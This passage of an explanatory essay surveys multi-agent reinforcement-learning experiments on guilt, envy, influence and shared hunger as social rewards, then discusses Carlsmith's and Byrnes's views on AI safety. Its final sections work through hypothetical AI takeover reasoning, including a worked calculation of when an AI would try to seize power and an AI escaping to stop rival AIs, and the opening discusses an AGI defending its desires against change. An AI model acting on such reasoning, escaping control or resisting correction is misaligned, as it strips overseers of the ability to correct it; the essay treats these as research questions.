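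By July 2026, Byrnes thought that designers would mostly have to let an AGI's desires keep changing, as people's do, and rely on the AGI to protect what it values. His earlier example was a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament, who would turn down a meditation workshop if it would leave him at peace with the world as it is. But an AGI with bad desires would protect those too, so this approach works only if its desires are already good when it becomes able to defend them.

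### Guilt, envy and influence in simple games

Byrnes's design has not been implemented yet, but researchers have been giving simpler social rewards to simulated agents since at least 2018. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In *Cleanup*, waste builds up in the water supply until no apples grow, so an agent has to leave the orchard and clean. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Ordinary RL agents, which were rewarded only for their own apples, did badly in both games.

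The researchers changed the reward using a formula from economics:

reward = own apples − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which one is ahead)

The α term acts like envy and the β term like guilt. The formula compares the agents' running totals of apples, in which older apples count for less. If one agent's total is 10 and the other four have 2 each, then at the values that gave the best results (α = 5 and β = 0.05), the leader loses 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 through guilt and each of the others loses 5 × (8 ÷ 4) = 10 through envy.

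In *Cleanup*, when all five agents in a group had a guilt signal, two of them regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the signal, which suggests that guilt helped by punishing selfishness immediately, long before the apples ran out. But most of the group needed the guilt signal, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

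Envy worked better in *Harvest*, where agents could fine one another. An agent lost 1 point for imposing a fine, and its target lost 50. One envious agent was enough to stop the others from overharvesting, though the group lost a great many points to fines. In a separate two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the richer player's apples, even though they gained no apples themselves.

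These results both support and complicate Byrnes's plan to leave out spite. Envy made agents destructive for no benefit, but it also made them enforce a rule that kept everyone fed. An agent without envy would need another reason to enforce rules. Byrnes suggests sympathy for the victims, which Hughes and colleagues did not test.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) used the same two games but rewarded agents for affecting what others do. After each action, an agent considers what else it could have done and how the other agents would have responded. The reward measures how far the others' actual plans differ from their average plans across those alternatives. Suppose another agent would go left 50% of the time on average, but goes left 90% of the time after the first agent's action. By the paper's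 measure, the influence is about 0.37. If the action had made no difference, the influence would be 0.

With this reward, groups eventually earned significantly more in both games than groups of ordinary agents. They also did better than agents that could see the others' actions but weren't rewarded for influence. In *Cleanup*, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple. The others could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their field of view.

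The researchers also let agents send each other messages. In *Cleanup*, the best results came from rewarding messages only for their influence, not for apples collected. Listeners could ignore messages, so an agent could gain influence only by sending something useful.

But an agent can influence others without helping them, as a person does by blocking a doorway. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents might influence one another in uncooperative ways, and that whether rewarding influence leads to cooperation may depend on the task.

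### Agents that share each other's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, came closer to Sympathy Reward. They based their simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has food and its partner has none. At each step, the first agent can eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats.

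The agents get reward for reducing a drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of bodily needs. The researchers compared four versions of the agent that had the food. The first had no information about its partner's energy, and its drive didn't depend on it. The second could see the partner's energy. The third couldn't see it, but had half of the partner's drive added to its own. The fourth could see the partner's energy and also had half of the partner's drive added to its own.

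*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, a longer paper by the same two researchers, gives the numbers behind the drive. The drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and about 0.05 when it is high, a difference of 2.94. When the first agent passes food instead of eating, it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. If its partner is hungry, passing food lowers the shared part of its drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, so passing is worthwhile even looking only one step ahead. Any share above a tenth would be enough, but with no share in its partner's drive, the agent would take the risk for no benefit.

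The simulation results matched this arithmetic. Agents without the shared drive rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner was hungry. Agents with the drive kept both agents fed. When they couldn't see their partner's energy, they passed food constantly, just in case. When they could, they passed it mainly when it was needed.

Unsurprisingly, the agents helped when their reward included their partner's hunger. The more useful finding is that seeing the hunger wasn't enough to make them help. This fits Byrnes's view that sociopaths can understand other people's feelings without caring about them. The result is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers gave their agents no other reason to help, such as the prospect of a favour in return.

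In another environment, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move. It would then starve unless the other brought it food. Only agents with the shared drive learned to fetch food and revive their partner.

These agents read their partner's energy directly from the simulator, which nobody can do with a real person. In the longer paper, the researchers therefore gave each agent a kind of face made of five numbers, which a fixed formula computes from its energy. An agent learns to work out its energy from its own face, then applies what it has learned to its partner's face. The researchers tested this in a corridor with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs.

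| What the agent with the food has | Trained to read faces | Not trained to read faces |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the partner's face | 356 | 368 |
| Sees an estimate of the partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Shares the partner's estimated drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Shares the drive and sees the face | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Shares the drive and sees the estimate | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would last about 333 steps, so the agents in the first two rows seem to have let it starve. The differences among the trained agents that shared the drive are small compared with the variation between runs. Sharing the drive helped even when the agent hadn't learned to read faces. The researchers didn't expect this and say it needs further study. This may be because even a wrong reading changes when the partner eats, which gives the agent some reason to feed it.

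This kind of sympathy also avoids part of the heroin problem. In the corridor, energy has a set point, and too much food is as bad as too little. The agent gains nothing by pushing its partner past the set point, whereas an agent rewarded for its partner's pleasure could always gain by increasing that pleasure. But someone locked in a room and fed through a tube would also be at the set point, so the agent would still need some respect for people's wishes.

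### What these rewards can detect

Most of these rewards are behaviorist, because they take no account of what the agent is thinking. An agent could plan to betray its partner later and still collect all of them now. The guilt and envy formula depends on how many apples and fines each agent has received. The first version of the influence reward uses the other agents' action probabilities, which are inner states of those agents rather than of the agent being rewarded. Likewise, the partner's energy, when it comes from the simulator, is an inner state of the partner.

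Two of the rewards do depend on estimates made inside the agent that receives them. In a later version of the influence experiment, each agent learns to predict what the others will do and uses those predictions to compute its own reward. The agents that read faces get reward based on their own estimate of their partner's hunger. This second reward is a simple version of Byrnes's proposal that a predictor trained on one's own feelings also responds to other people's.

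It still leaves out what Byrnes considers most important. The estimate comes from a face the agent can see, and nobody tested whether the agent would care about a partner it could only remember or imagine. The simulated faces also can't be faked, and both agents produce them with the same formula. A real AGI would have no human face or body to learn from, and people can smile when they are miserable. An agent rewarded for smiles might find it easier to get people to smile than to help them.

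None of these experiments gave agents anything like Approval Reward either, so they don't test whether pride and shame would restrain sympathy, as Byrnes's design requires.

### Safety without human motives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that designers need to copy human motives. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will produce AIs with a messy mix of alien drives and that such AIs would destroy us. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange, but argues that an AI's motives have to be almost perfect only if it will optimise the whole future without accepting correction. They can be much further from perfect in an AI that follows instructions safely. He compares such an AI to image classifiers, which don't recognise cats the way people do but are reliable enough to be useful.

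Carlsmith cares most that an AI turns down chances to seize power, and he thinks this depends mainly on its motives about its own actions. In his view, the AI should check whether a requested action follows its instructions, and it should refuse to lie now even if this means that it will tell five lies later. Byrnes also wants AIs to have desires about their own conduct, but he would get these from human-like pride, while Carlsmith thinks they need not be human-like in origin or content.

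Carlsmith also points out that a designer can change what an AI is able to do as well as what it wants. Suppose an AI values taking over at 100, would lose 50 if it tried and failed, and has an aversion to trying that subtracts 30 whether or not it succeeds. If its chance of success is 60%, trying is worth 60 − 20 − 30 = 10. Better security that cuts the chance to 40% lowers the value of trying to 40 − 30 − 30 = −20. A better reward function that raises the aversion to 45 would also deter the AI, since 60 − 20 − 45 = −5. But if the AI is certain to succeed, the aversion has to be greater than 100 to deter it.

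This calculation explains much of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Byrnes. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which people could still restrain and use to make later ones safe. Byrnes assumes a superintelligence that could take over at any time, so for him almost everything depends on its motives. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with enough routes to power could get around a ban on any one of them. He thinks relying on strange drives in AIs smarter than humans might work, but he calls it extremely dangerous.

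A commenter on Byrnes's July 2026 notes proposed making the AI risk-averse, drawing on work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on ruling the world, almost regardless of what it wanted to buy. Byrnes replied that such an AI might also see rival AIs as a risk. It could then decide that it had a better chance of stopping them by escaping than by staying and giving advice.

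The training environment matters too. Another commenter compared choosing a reward function to editing a baby's genes, which can't guarantee that the child will become the next Nelson Mandela, and suggested teaching AIs gradually, as parents teach children. Byrnes agreed that designers have to plan the reward function and the training environment together. But he thinks that no upbringing could make up for a bad enough reward function, and that an AGI that keeps learning will eventually learn from the real world, which its programmers don't control. He also pointed out that identical twins have very similar personalities even when they grow up in different families. This is good evidence that genes matter, but those twins all grew up in human families, usually in the same country, so it doesn't show how the same drives would develop in a data centre.
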